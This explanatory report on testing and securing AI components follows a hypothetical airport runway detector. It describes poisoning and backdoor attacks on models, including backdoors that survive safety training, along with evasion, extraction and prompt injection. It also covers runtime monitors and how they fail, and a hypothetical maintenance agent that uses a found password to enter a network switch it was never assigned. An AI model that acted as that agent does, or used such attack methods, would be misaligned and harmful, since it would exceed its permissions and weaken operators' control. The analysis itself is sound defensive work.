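*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) avoided this problem by adding ten densities of artificial fog to the same test images. The study trained one version of a drone detector on clear images and another on an equal mixture of clear and foggy ones, and repeated each training three times. The scores below use a stricter measure than the one in the road study.

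| Fog in the test images | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| Lightest of ten levels | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| Third level | 0.188 | 0.463 |
| Fifth level | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| Heaviest | 0.022 | 0.093 |

The version of the drone detector trained on clear images lost 96% of its score between clear air and the heaviest fog, and about 70% of that loss came by the third fog level. By then, the share of drones it found had dropped from 92% to 38%, although the boxes it still drew were about as accurate as before. Testing only in clear air and the heaviest fog would not show how early the detector fails.

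The 96% may overstate the effect of real fog. The artificial fog was thickest in the middle of the picture, where camera operators had kept most of the drones. In a single run with evenly spread fog, the loss was about 80%. A drone against a plain sky also has little contrast to lose, which might explain why fog affected this detector so much more than the ones in the road study. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found a similar pattern in three other drone detectors. Training on clean images alone produced the lowest and least stable scores in fog, and adding foggy images to the training made them higher and more stable.

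Training on fog reduced the detector's score in clear air by 9%. The mixed training raises the average score only if level-five fog is present more than about 14% of the time, so an airport with such fog 5% of the time would reject it on that basis. But the detector is most useful in poor visibility, because in clear weather a controller can see a truck through the window.

The airport could instead restrict when it relies on the system. An operational design domain states the conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as daylight with at least 800 metres of visibility. Larwood and colleagues suggest designing for a margin beyond the expected conditions and warning operators when the system nears the edge of its domain. They add that a system may have difficulty detecting that edge, and that how to check whether a domain is valid is still an open research problem.

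### Drift after fielding

Conditions can also slowly move away from the training data. The National Academies committee's examples include dirt on a sensor, changing landscapes in satellite images and updates to a sensor's software. In these cases the images change but the right answers usually stay the same, which engineers call data drift. In concept drift, the right answers change, for example if the airport decides that mowers beside the runway should now trigger an alert. NIST warns that AI systems may need more frequent maintenance because of drift.

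Drift is hard to detect because nobody routinely labels the images once a system is in use. The runway system logs its alerts, but a missed truck leaves no entry. A fall from 60 alerts a day to 54 could mean that fewer vehicles crossed the runway or that the detector got worse. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on three workshops and 87 papers, found that correct labels are often late, costly or unavailable after deployment, and that practitioners had trouble deciding what counts as normal performance and how large a change should trigger a review.

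The airport could look for drift by staging 50 crossings a month. If the miss rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the expected number of misses would rise from one to two, but even at the old rate, about a quarter of months would have two or more misses by chance. Comparing the alerts with an independent record of vehicle movements, such as radio transponder logs, would provide much more data.

Developers can respond to drift by retraining, and some models keep learning while in use. Regression tests check that a change has not broken something that used to work. For models that keep learning in use, the Department of Defense says these tests need to cover both worst and average performance. For example, a detector that has just learned to find trucks in snow may have become worse at finding them at dusk.

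### Misplaced trust

Even an accurate alert prevents an accident only if the air traffic controller uses it properly. Larwood and colleagues use the example of a hypothetical AI assistant that recommends landing orders to controllers. They based it on a December 2023 incident in which a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after it declared a fuel emergency.

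If small changes in the data keep altering the assistant's recommendation, the controller may not have time to understand it. After this happens several times, the controller may start ignoring the assistant, which Larwood and colleagues call disuse, or following its advice without understanding it, which they call misuse. Either could look like human error even though it began with the assistant's unstable output.

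When controllers trust a camera system too much, they can miss more than they would without it. Suppose controllers working without the system notice 90% of vehicles on the runway. With it, they act on every alert but notice only 40% of the vehicles it misses, because they look outside less. If the system misses 2% of vehicles, the controllers overlook 1.2%, compared with 10% without it. If it misses 30% on a dark night, they overlook 18%, which is worse than the 10% they would overlook without it.

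Testing the detector and the controllers separately would not reveal this. A tester would have to suppress some alerts in a simulator and count how many vehicles the controllers still noticed. The Department of Defense also advises testers to check whether people and machines made their decisions for valid reasons. A controller who sends an aircraft around because of the wind, without noticing the truck, gets a good outcome only by luck.

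Researchers have well-established measures of human stress and workload but are still developing measures of how well people and AI work together. Rao and colleagues found too little research on how people and AI systems influence each other over time. NIST suggests that data on how often and why people overrule a system may be worth collecting.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance can limit the damage when a learned component becomes unreliable. Engineers run the learned component in parallel with a less capable but more dependable one, and a monitor continually selects which output to use. According to the Department of Defense, the monitor might check whether the system is in a state that was rare in training, whether the input or output is outside the range seen in training, and whether a tiny change in the input would alter the output. At the airport, the fallback could be a vehicle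 sensor buried in the runway, which can't identify a vehicle but works in the dark.

This arrangement adds new ways to fail. The monitor may not detect unfamiliar conditions, or it may switch repeatedly in patchy fog and interrupt the alert each time. The buried sensor may fail under snow, just when the system depends on it. The guidebook also warns of unexpected interactions between the parts. If the fallback is a person, testers have to consider attention, fatigue and response time. They also have to consider visibility, because if the system has switched off the detector in fog, a controller looking out of the window won't be able to see either.

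The combined system's miss rate depends heavily on how reliably the monitor switches to the buried sensor. Suppose the detector misses 40% of vehicles in unfamiliar conditions, the buried sensor misses 5%, and the monitor switches to the sensor in 90% of cases. The combined system then misses 8.5% of vehicles, and almost half of those misses occur in the 10% of cases where the monitor fails to switch.

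Even 90% could be optimistic, since the National Academies committee wrote that AI models cannot robustly detect when data are unlike their training data. The detector's own confidence scores are also of limited use, because a truck it misses has no box and therefore no score. In the study by Mahin and colleagues, three of the five detectors had confidence scores that matched their accuracy about as well at night as in daylight, but this comparison covers only the boxes a detector draws. A separate light or visibility meter could warn the monitor even when the detector outputs nothing.

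The National Academies committee recommended testing a monitor by making the model fail on purpose and checking that the monitor detects the failure. The committee was concerned with hidden attacks, but a tester at the airport could run much the same test by smearing dirt on the lens.

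## Attacks on the parts of a system that learn

An attacker can deliberately cause many of the failures that fog, dirt and poor training data cause by accident. For example, a detector could miss a truck because the camera lens is smeared, because someone painted the truck in a pattern the detector handles badly, or because someone mislabelled similar trucks in the training images two years earlier.

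*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's classification of these attacks, which covers only those that exploit the way a model learns from data. Stealing a password or flooding the airport's network may also be an attack on an AI-enabled system, but the classification leaves these to ordinary cyber security. The main classes differ in what the attacker needs, what the system loses and when the attack happens.

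| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Property lost | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Some control of the training data, the parameters or the training code | Integrity or availability, sometimes confidentiality | Training |
| Evasion | Control of what the model receives as input | Integrity | Use |
| Extraction | Ability to send the model queries | Confidentiality | Use |
| Direct prompt injection | Ability to type text into the system | Any of the three; can also enable misuse | Use |
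| Indirect prompt injection | Control of a document or web page that the model processes | Any of the three | Use |

Misuse is a separate goal in the classification because it doesn't match any of the three properties. If a user gets a chatbot to give instructions that its owner tried to block, the owner's restriction has failed, even though the service is still running and may not have leaked any secrets.

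Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can do little more than send inputs and look at the outputs. Testers use white-box attacks to find out how badly a model can fail, so a successful one doesn't prove that an outsider could do the same.

### Poisoning

In a poisoning attack, an attacker interferes with training to make the finished model misbehave. The crudest version damages the model's overall performance, for example by attaching wrong labels to many images. Developers can usually detect this because the ordinary accuracy scores drop. A targeted attack changes the output for only a few chosen inputs and may leave average accuracy almost unchanged.

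A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger. The attacker adds the trigger, such as a small patch, to some of the training images and gives those images the label the model should produce when it sees the trigger. The trained model then works normally until the trigger appears. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against facial recognition. At the airport, the detector might miss any truck with a particular sticker on its roof but detect every other truck. The attacker usually needs access to the training data and, later, to the scene.

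Retraining a model to keep up with drift gives attackers more opportunities to corrupt it. Some factories use learned detectors to spot attacks on their control systems, and retrain the detectors on recent sensor data as the plant changes. An attacker who imitates faulty sensors while that data is being collected can train the detector to accept the same signals in a real attack. Several of the documented poisoning cases also involved systems that kept learning from outsiders. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot in 2016 after less than 24 hours of conversations with Twitter users, and attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter.

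Developers of large language models collect much of their training text from the web, where almost anyone can publish. Some datasets are just lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and replace their pages.

Training on more text may not make larger language models harder to poison, because an attacker may not need to control a fixed percentage of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had over 20 times as much training data as the smallest. Those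 documents made up only about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack did not work reliably with 100 documents.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that does little harm, and the experiment doesn't show that so few documents could plant a more complicated one, such as writing insecure code. Its models were also small compared with commercial ones. But the experiment suggests that checking a sample of the data is a weak defence. If 250 poisoned documents were hidden among 100 million, an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have about a 2.5% chance of finding any.

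### Evasion

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model. In digital images, the changes can be too small for a person to notice. Physical versions are usually visible but look harmless. Researchers have fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers, and facial recognition with printed spectacle frames.

A detector like the one at the airport is harder to fool than a model that assigns one label to a whole image, because the attacker has to defeat it across many possible box positions and sizes. The pattern also has to keep working as distance, angle and light change, as they all do when a truck drives along a runway.

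Attackers often don't need to know a model's parameters. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to find an input that fools a classifier. An attacker who can't query the target at all can train a similar model, find an attack that works on it and try that attack on the target. This often succeeds, perhaps because models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between categories.

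Real attackers may use much simpler methods. One commercial product checks for phishing pages, which are fake web pages that trick people into giving away passwords. Among 4,600 pages that its image classifier had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using mathematical optimisation. A test team that tried only sophisticated attacks from research papers could miss these simpler ones.

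Developers can make a model more resistant by generating such attacks during training and labelling the altered images correctly. As with training on fog, this usually makes the model perform somewhat worse on clean images. Many other defences have failed soon after publication. Vassilev and colleagues describe one project that bypassed ten methods of detecting altered inputs and another that defeated 13 defences by designing attacks for each one. Older attacks alone are therefore a weak test of a defence.

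### Extraction

A model's outputs can reveal things its owner wants to keep secret. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they trained on, so an unusually small error is evidence that the record was included. If the model was trained on data from a study of patients with a rare disease, a successful attack could reveal someone's diagnosis. Other attacks recover pieces of the training data or estimate what share of the records have some sensitive property.

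An attacker may also use queries to build a working copy of the model. For the runway detector, this is probably a bigger danger than leaked training images, since the attacker could test paint patterns on the copy in private.

Differential privacy, which usually works by adding carefully chosen noise during training, limits what an attacker can learn about any one record. Its strictest form guarantees that including a record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The 2020 United States census used ε = 19.61. Under the strict definition, that would allow a factor of about 330 million, so the guarantee alone would ensure very little privacy. Actual protection may be much stronger but is hard to estimate, and Vassilev and colleagues recommend testing it with simulated attacks. Differential privacy protects only the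 training data, so it doesn't prevent anyone from copying the model.

### Prompt injection and misuse

A large language model receives outside text through the same channel as its developer's instructions. Attackers can exploit this by putting instructions in the outside text. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command.

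In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the system. If the aim is to get around restrictions on what the model may produce, the attack is also called a jailbreak. In indirect prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in a document, email or web page, and the user is often the victim.

Suppose the airport adds an assistant, based on a language model, that reads emails from contractors and drafts a daily list of runway closures. An attacker who has only the assistant's email address could send it an email with hidden instructions. These might cause it to leave a closure off the list, which would be a loss of integrity. If the assistant can send email, the instructions might cause it to forward private messages. If they set it an endless task, nobody would get a list.

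The danger is greater for agents, which repeatedly call a model and use its output to choose actions, such as running code. Current defences don't stop every injection, so Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing systems on the assumption that some will succeed. The airport could let the assistant draft the list but not publish it, and have a person compare the draft with the contractors' original requests. This would limit the damage as long as that person kept reading the drafts before approving them.

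### Whether an attacker has to break in first

The National Academies committee argued in 2023 that the most likely attacks on AI depend on ordinary cyber access. An intruder in the network can change the training data, the model, the software or the output, so the committee called strong cyber security the first line of defence. It found that research on attacking AI had focused on attacks that require unrestricted access to the model, and judged these unlikely to be practical against the Air Force's protected systems.

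The committee also gave exceptions. An enemy can use camouflage or change the surroundings without accessing the network. Some attacks that extract training data need only limited access to the model, and an attack developed on an easily available model may also work against a protected one.

The real incidents in Vassilev and colleagues also cast doubt on the committee's claim. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some by people who wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of others. None of these methods requires breaking into a computer. The attackers on Tay and Gmail likewise used services that were open to the public. But the committee was writing about military systems, which outsiders usually can't query or send training data to, so its claim is more plausible there than for a public chatbot or a model trained on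 web pages.

The runway camera falls in between. Its network is closed, but it films a place where contractors drive trucks. A contractor could paint a truck with a pattern developed to fool a similar detector. Good network security would still help, because the contractor couldn't see the detector's output to check whether the pattern worked.

Even if most attacks do come through the network, defending the network changes which attacks matter most. Of the 0.1 attempted attacks a year in the earlier example, suppose 0.08 come through the network and 0.02 use paint, and that 40% of each succeed:

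0.08 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.04 successful attacks a year

A message authentication code then reduces the success rate of the network attacks to 5%:

0.08 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.012 successful attacks a year

The airport was right to start with the network, since securing it prevented 70% of the successful attacks. But attacks using paint now make up two-thirds of those that remain, up from a fifth, and more network security would not stop them.

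### Flaws with no line to patch

The routine for fixing security flaws in ordinary software works badly for learned components. With ordinary software, a security team usually finds the faulty code, fixes it, checks that the attack no longer works and sends the same fix to every user.

A backdoor is spread across a model's parameters, so there may be no faulty line of code to find. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to check these parameters as they often can open-source code. Developers can retrain the model or remove parts of it, but must then repeat earlier tests. A light repair may also fail, because some backdoors survive further training on clean data, including safety training.

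A flaw can also return after a successful repair. If developers remove the backdoor from the runway detector but leave the poisoned images in their archive, next winter's retraining may reintroduce it. They need to find and remove the images as well as fix the model, and repeat the attack after each retraining to check that the backdoor has not returned.

Confirming a repair is harder when an attack works only some of the time. Language model output is often partly random, and a painted truck looks slightly different in every camera image. Suppose an injected instruction succeeds in 5% of attempts. A tester who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing no successes and may wrongly report that the system is safe. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 attempts with no successes.

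The version users install may also differ from the one testers examined. Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, so it can run on small devices such as phones. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker can design a language model that appears harmless at full precision and becomes harmful after compression. Testers who examine only the original could approve a model that is dangerous in use.

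### Severity scores

Security teams commonly rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a standardised vocabulary for scoring the severity of individual flaws. Version 4.0 scores each flaw from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how an attacker reaches the system, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to take part. It also depends on the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the flawed system and in others connected to it. Teams can then adjust the score for known attacks and for their own circumstances.

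The weak checksum on the runway video fits CVSS well. An intruder can exploit it over the network to damage the video's integrity, which affects the connected alert system. The painted truck fits badly because CVSS's category for physical attacks is meant for attackers who handle the vulnerable device, and the painter never goes near the camera. The video also accurately shows a painted truck, so its integrity is arguably intact. Two careful analysts could score this flaw quite differently.

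CVSS also rates attack complexity as only low or high, so an injection that works 5% of the time could get the same score as one that works 60% of the time. The score measures severity, not risk, because it leaves out how often anyone will attempt the attack and what a success would cost the airport. A manager therefore can't use it as an expected loss.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has a scoring system for AI called AIVSS. It builds on CVSS and adds factors that matter for agents, such as how independently they act and what tools they can use. These factors would help the airport distinguish an assistant that publishes runway closures from one that only drafts them. They would help less with the detector, which has no tools and takes no actions.

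Jackson and colleagues object more broadly that established cyber frameworks, including CVSS, were designed for human attackers whose methods are fairly stable. The frameworks don't account for AI systems that carry out attacks themselves, or for rapid improvements in AI that make a known flaw easier to exploit. An analyst might correctly rate the paint attack as difficult in January, but if a new AI model made it easy by June, the score would be out of date even though the flaw hadn't changed.

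### Data and models from outside suppliers

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) looked for weaknesses in the design, development, deployment and maintenance of AI systems. Researchers reviewed academic, government and industry publications up to February 2024, collected 23 case studies of real or demonstrated attacks, and interviewed five organisations in insurance, banking and media. Some of the organisations did not know they were using AI, and the others knew about the risks but lacked the expertise to assess them.

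Of the 100 publications the assessment counted, 22 discussed collecting and preparing data, but only seven investigated distribution and maintenance. A supplier delivers the runway detector and later retrains it during those stages, so researchers had paid the least attention to a period when poisoned data could still enter.

The assessment classified a weakness as an AI weakness if it would not exist without AI, and as a software weakness otherwise. By this rule, the checksum is a software problem and the painted truck is an AI problem. Many attacks involve both. If an intruder uses a stolen password to add poisoned images to the supplier's archive, the password problem would exist without AI but the backdoor would not. An airport that assigned the two problems to different teams might change the password without checking the images.

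Governments have since published more specific advice on suppliers. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), a cyber security and electronic intelligence agency, issued supply-chain guidance in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The version from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (NCSC-NZ, 2026), divides the supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. The guidance links its risks to NIST's classification of attacks where possible, and leaves each organisation to prioritise measures based on its own risk assessment.

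The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) summarises a revision that added advice on assessing the integrity of the supply chain, quarantining and testing data before using it internally, and testing whether models perform as expected. An airport could keep new training images on a separate computer until someone had checked them, and run its own staged crossings before accepting a retrained detector. If the supplier publishes a cryptographic hash for each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents, the airport could also check that its copy produces the same hash. A match would show that nobody had changed the file since the supplier calculated the hash, but would not reveal images poisoned before then.

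Performance tests have a similar gap. They should catch poisoning that makes a detector worse in general, but a detector with a backdoor can pass every staged crossing if none of the trucks carries the trigger. The National Academies committee considered it intractable to test for every possible trigger. It recommended making poisoning difficult and monitoring models in use for drops in performance. A monitor that tracks average performance would probably not detect one missed truck. To defend against a backdoor that hides a single vehicle, the airport would therefore depend mostly on controlling who can add training images and on a second sensor that doesn't use the camera.

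## Where AI risk and cyber risk overlap

Different teams would normally handle the airport's two main defences against a backdoor. A security team controls who can add training images, and safety engineers choose the second sensor. To divide such work sensibly, the airport has to know whether a risk is an AI risk, a cyber risk or both. It can't decide this just by checking for an attacker, because an intruder may never touch the AI, and an AI agent can break into a computer without anyone wanting it to.

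### Target, tool or source

A more useful question is what part the AI plays. AI is the target when someone attacks it, for example by poisoning its training images. It is a tool when someone uses it to attack something else, for example by writing a convincing email that tricks an airport employee into giving away a password. It is the source when its own behaviour causes the harm, such as when the detector misses a truck in fog.

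American officials have been working towards a similar division. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, proposed two categories of incident. In the first, AI is the object, and an adversary compromises the security of an AI system. In the second, AI is the subject, and its use or failure causes harm in some other way. The second covers both malfunction, such as a chatbot inventing facts, and misuse, such as a criminal using a model to help make a bioweapon. Malfunction and misuse need different responses, since a provider can close the criminal's account but has to repair the chatbot.

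Sean McGregor heads the Responsible AI Collaborative, which has collected more than 6,000 reports of AI incidents. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) separated accidents, security incidents and misuse, but added that misuse becomes a security matter when the provider has put restrictions in place. For example, the provider has had a security incident if someone gets a phishing email out of a hosted chatbot that is supposed to refuse to write one, but not if they use a model with no restrictions to bypass, even though the recipient gets the same email.

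In that case the airport may own no AI. NIST computer scientist Alex Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, asked what guidance suits incidents in which only the attacker uses AI. For the airport, a stolen password is the same event whether a person or an AI wrote the email. AI may still raise the risk by increasing the frequency of attempts or their likelihood of success, which are two of the terms in the security product.

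### Four cases on one runway

Suppose the airport also installs a maintenance agent, a program based on a language model that reads the camera's logs and restarts the camera when it freezes. One night the agent finds that the fault is in a network switch, not the camera. Nobody has asked it to touch the switch, but it finds a password in an old configuration file, logs in and reboots the switch. For two minutes, the reboot also cuts off the computer that controls the runway lights.

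| Case | Role of the airport's AI | Cyber risk? | AI risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder uses a stolen password to cut the camera feed | None | Yes | No |
| Someone adds poisoned images to the training archive | Target, later source | Yes | Yes |
| The detector misses a truck in fog | Source | No | Yes |
| The maintenance agent enters the switch unprompted | Source | Yes, as an effect | Yes, as the cause |

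The stolen password is only a cyber risk under the British government's rule, because it would be a problem without AI too. The poisoned images are both a cyber risk and an AI risk, because an outsider corrupts the data and this later causes the detector to miss a truck.

It is hard to say whether a detector error caused by fog is a cyber incident. NIST's glossary definition of a security incident doesn't require an attacker. It covers any event that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information, as well as breaches of security policy, so lightning that destroys a network switch qualifies. Fog arguably does too, because it makes the computer's record of vehicles inaccurate, which is a loss of integrity. But by that reasoning every detector error would be a cyber incident, and the security team would get a report each time the detector missed a mower.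 Raunak and Cihon's working definition of an attack on AI adds the words "without lawful authority", which are difficult to apply to fog.

In the agent's case, the operator of the runway lights has lost availability and needs to respond as they would to any other outage, while whoever runs the agent needs to find out why it entered the switch.

### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework sorts security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A profile sets priorities within the framework for a particular setting. In December 2025, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, published a preliminary draft for AI. It has three focus areas:

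- **Secure** covers attacks on AI systems, including their data, models and supply chains. At the airport, this includes the archive of training images.
- **Defend** covers the use of AI in cyber defence, for example to sort through thousands of network alerts and pick out the few that matter.
- **Thwart** covers resilience against attackers who use AI, such as the author of the phishing email.

Secure deals with AI as a target, Defend with AI as a tool for defenders, and Thwart with AI as a tool for attackers. No focus area is devoted to AI as a source of harm, and the draft states that considerations beyond cybersecurity are outside its scope. It does account for new risks from defensive AI. If a defensive agent mistook the runway video for an attack and blocked it, the airport would lose availability through an AI error, so the profile would apply, but it would not cover errors caused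 by fog.

The draft also does not define "AI" and includes expert systems, which the Department of Defense tests as ordinary software. An organisation that follows both could reasonably use the profile to secure a rule-based scheduler and test it like any other program.

The profile is unfinished. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and held three online working sessions in April and May. It has since renamed the project, because the Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. In mid-November 2026, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

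### When an agent exceeds its task

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for managing incidents while training or testing AI agents. They defined an "SI control incident", which covers much of what the profile omits. According to an article in the National Law Review, such an incident has three elements:

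1. One or more agents take significant actions.
2. Neither the operator nor an adversary instructed the agents to take them.
3. The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures, explicit or implicit, that the operator imposed to limit the task or keep humans in charge.

The agencies distinguish a control incident, which originates from an AI system, from the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which targets a system or its information. One event can be both, as at the airport. The maintenance agent wasn't explicitly told to leave the switch alone, but limiting its task to the camera implied that instruction. The password in the old file doesn't excuse the agent either, because the agencies' examples of control incidents include exploiting a weakness introduced by human error.

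Other examples involve no computer breach, such as moving physical equipment, contacting outsiders or spending money without authorisation. An agent that bought the airport an $8,000 replacement camera without approval could cause a control incident even if every password and network worked as intended. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the switch had rejected the old password, the attempt would probably count as a near-miss.

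The definition of a control incident is meant to cover cases in which the agent itself departed from its mandate, so it excludes prompt injection. Suppose a contractor's email contains a hidden instruction to reboot the switch, and the agent follows it. The lights go off just as before, but an adversary directed the action, so the agencies treat it as instructed. They treat the actions of an intentionally backdoored model the same way.

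This exclusion makes sense because injections and unprompted break-ins need different repairs. After an injection, the airport can block the sender and stop the agent from treating emails as orders. An unprompted break-in has no sender to block, and the agent may do the same thing the next time a camera freezes, so the airport has to tighten the agent's permissions or get its developer to change how it behaves. Injection is still a cybersecurity incident, and Raunak and Cihon list it among attacks on AI.

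The exclusion is less helpful during the first hours of an incident. Responders can see from the log that the agent rebooted the switch, but they may need days to find a hidden instruction among thousands of emails. Some cases are mixed. An attacker might use an injected email to request only a list of cameras, and the agent might break into the switch to compile it. The attacker directed the list but not the break-in, so the definition could reasonably be read as either including or excluding the case.

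An executive at Mitiga, which sells security services, raised another objection in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The article estimates that about half of the events that AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party. For that party, the event is an intrusion whatever the agent's reasons. The executive has a commercial interest, but the point follows from the agencies' own contrast between target and source. Under the practices, operators should notify affected parties. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the main audience is organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, so the practices are less useful to the airport itself.

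### NIST's plan for incident guidance

NIST plans to update its general guide to responding to security incidents, Special Publication 800-61, to cover AI, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Part A would deal with cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would deal with misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The plan sets no deadlines.

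The division matches the four cases fairly well. The existing guide covers the stolen password, Part A would cover the poisoned images, and Part B would cover fog. The maintenance agent would need Part B for its behaviour and the existing guide for the outage it caused. But the airport has to know the cause before it can choose the right guide. The first sign of the poisoned images would be a missed truck, which looks like a malfunction, so the airport might open Part B for what is really an attack.

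Part B may also be harder to write. In a talk abstract published by NIST (2026), Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services called the usual four phases of incident response (preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards) proven, but argued that each needs rethinking for AI. Saul was writing about attacks, where a responder can at least eradicate malicious code. When the detector misses something in fog, there is nothing to eradicate, and recovery may mean running the airport without the detector until spring. If NIST finished only Part A, organisations would have better guidance for the incidents they already handle best.

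### The case for extending cyber security

Many practitioners would rather adapt existing approaches than create a separate discipline for AI. NIST (2025) slides summarising feedback on the planned profile include the advice "Don't re-invent wheel". CISA also presents AI red teaming as part of proven methods for evaluating software. In April 2026, security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on agents. Edwards (2026) reports in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* that the guidance lists risks from an agent's behaviour alongside familiar risks from excessive privileges and poor configuration.

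The best argument for this approach is that many security controls work whatever the cause of an incident. If the switch accepts commands from only two technicians' computers, it will reject commands from an intruder, an agent following an injected instruction and an agent acting unprompted, so the airport doesn't need to predict which of them will try. The airport also has a security team with logs, procedures and someone on call at night, while few airports have a team for AI behaviour.

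Existing cyber security tools would need changes to cover AI risk. Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* also reports their concern about containment. Security teams often isolate an infected computer, but an agent with access to several connected services may keep acting through the others. A team that knows this can revoke the agent's credentials everywhere, so these gaps are more a reason to extend cyber security than evidence that it can't be extended.

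Harm that occurs without a security failure is a more serious problem for this position. Access rules, for example, will not make the detector work in fog. NIST's workshop report, as described by MeriTalk, also distinguishes a technically secure system from a harmless one. Extending cyber security therefore works well for AI that acts through accounts and networks, but poorly for AI that causes harm by giving a person the wrong information.

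### The case for a joint framework

Others want to treat safety and security together. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for United States intelligence agencies, uses the term "AI incident" for both unintentional failures, such as data drift, and deliberate attacks, such as poisoning.

One reason to do this is that responders often can't tell the two apart at first. *Why do cybersecurity organizations refuse to identify control system cyber incidents?*, a Control Global article about industrial equipment, points out that a malicious incident can look unintentional. For example, an intruder who dims the runway video at dusk would probably want the airport to blame the weather.

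Safety and security measures can also interfere with each other. For example, the security team might make the alert screen lock after ten minutes without a keystroke, to keep strangers from using it. But a controller may watch the screen for an hour without touching it, and the lock would then hide an alert. The safety engineer might suggest removing the lock, but that would let a visitor switch off the tone. If the security team and the safety engineer analysed the screen together, they could lock the settings and leave the alerts visible.

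McGregor's slides suggest a drawback to reporting security flaws and accidents together. Companies collaborate on security flaws, but accident data can expose them to product liability claims. If a company had to report both through one system, it might ask its lawyers to review everything, and a warning about poisoned images could arrive weeks later than it does now. McGregor recommended specifying types of incident and naming them separately. These concerns weaken the case for a single public reporting system, but they have little bearing on whether an airport's own teams should work from one analysis.

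### Khlaaf's case against borrowed methods

In a paper written in 2023 but not posted to a preprint server until 2026, Khlaaf argues that cyber security methods can mislead people who use them to assess safety. Her central objection follows from her definitions of safety and security. Threat modelling, the practice of listing who might attack a system and how, deals only with security. An analyst who used it on the runway camera would list everyone able to alter the video, and could do this perfectly without considering fog.

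Some AI researchers had proposed bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and wanted to rank the reported harms with security scoring systems. Khlaaf also objects to this, because the scores are subjective and apply to individual vulnerabilities rather than to a system's design. For example, the detector that reports every mower may be the most dangerous thing in the tower, but it has no vulnerability to score.

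The term "red teaming" has changed meaning in a way that can cause false confidence. In cyber security, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers often use the term for probing a language model for harmful outputs and then updating the model. Khlaaf considers this closer to stress testing, which looks for failures at the edges of a system's operating range. An airport manager who reads that a red team has examined the maintenance agent might assume that the staff would notice an intruder, even though the exercise did not test them.

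Khlaaf also criticizes methods borrowed from hardware safety. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers go through a machine's parts and work out how each can fail and what would happen next. The method works best when they have measured how often parts fail at random. Runway lamps burn out more or less at random, but a detector trained on too few examples of fog will keep missing trucks in fog until someone changes it. Engineers who analyze parts separately can also overlook accidents in which every part works.

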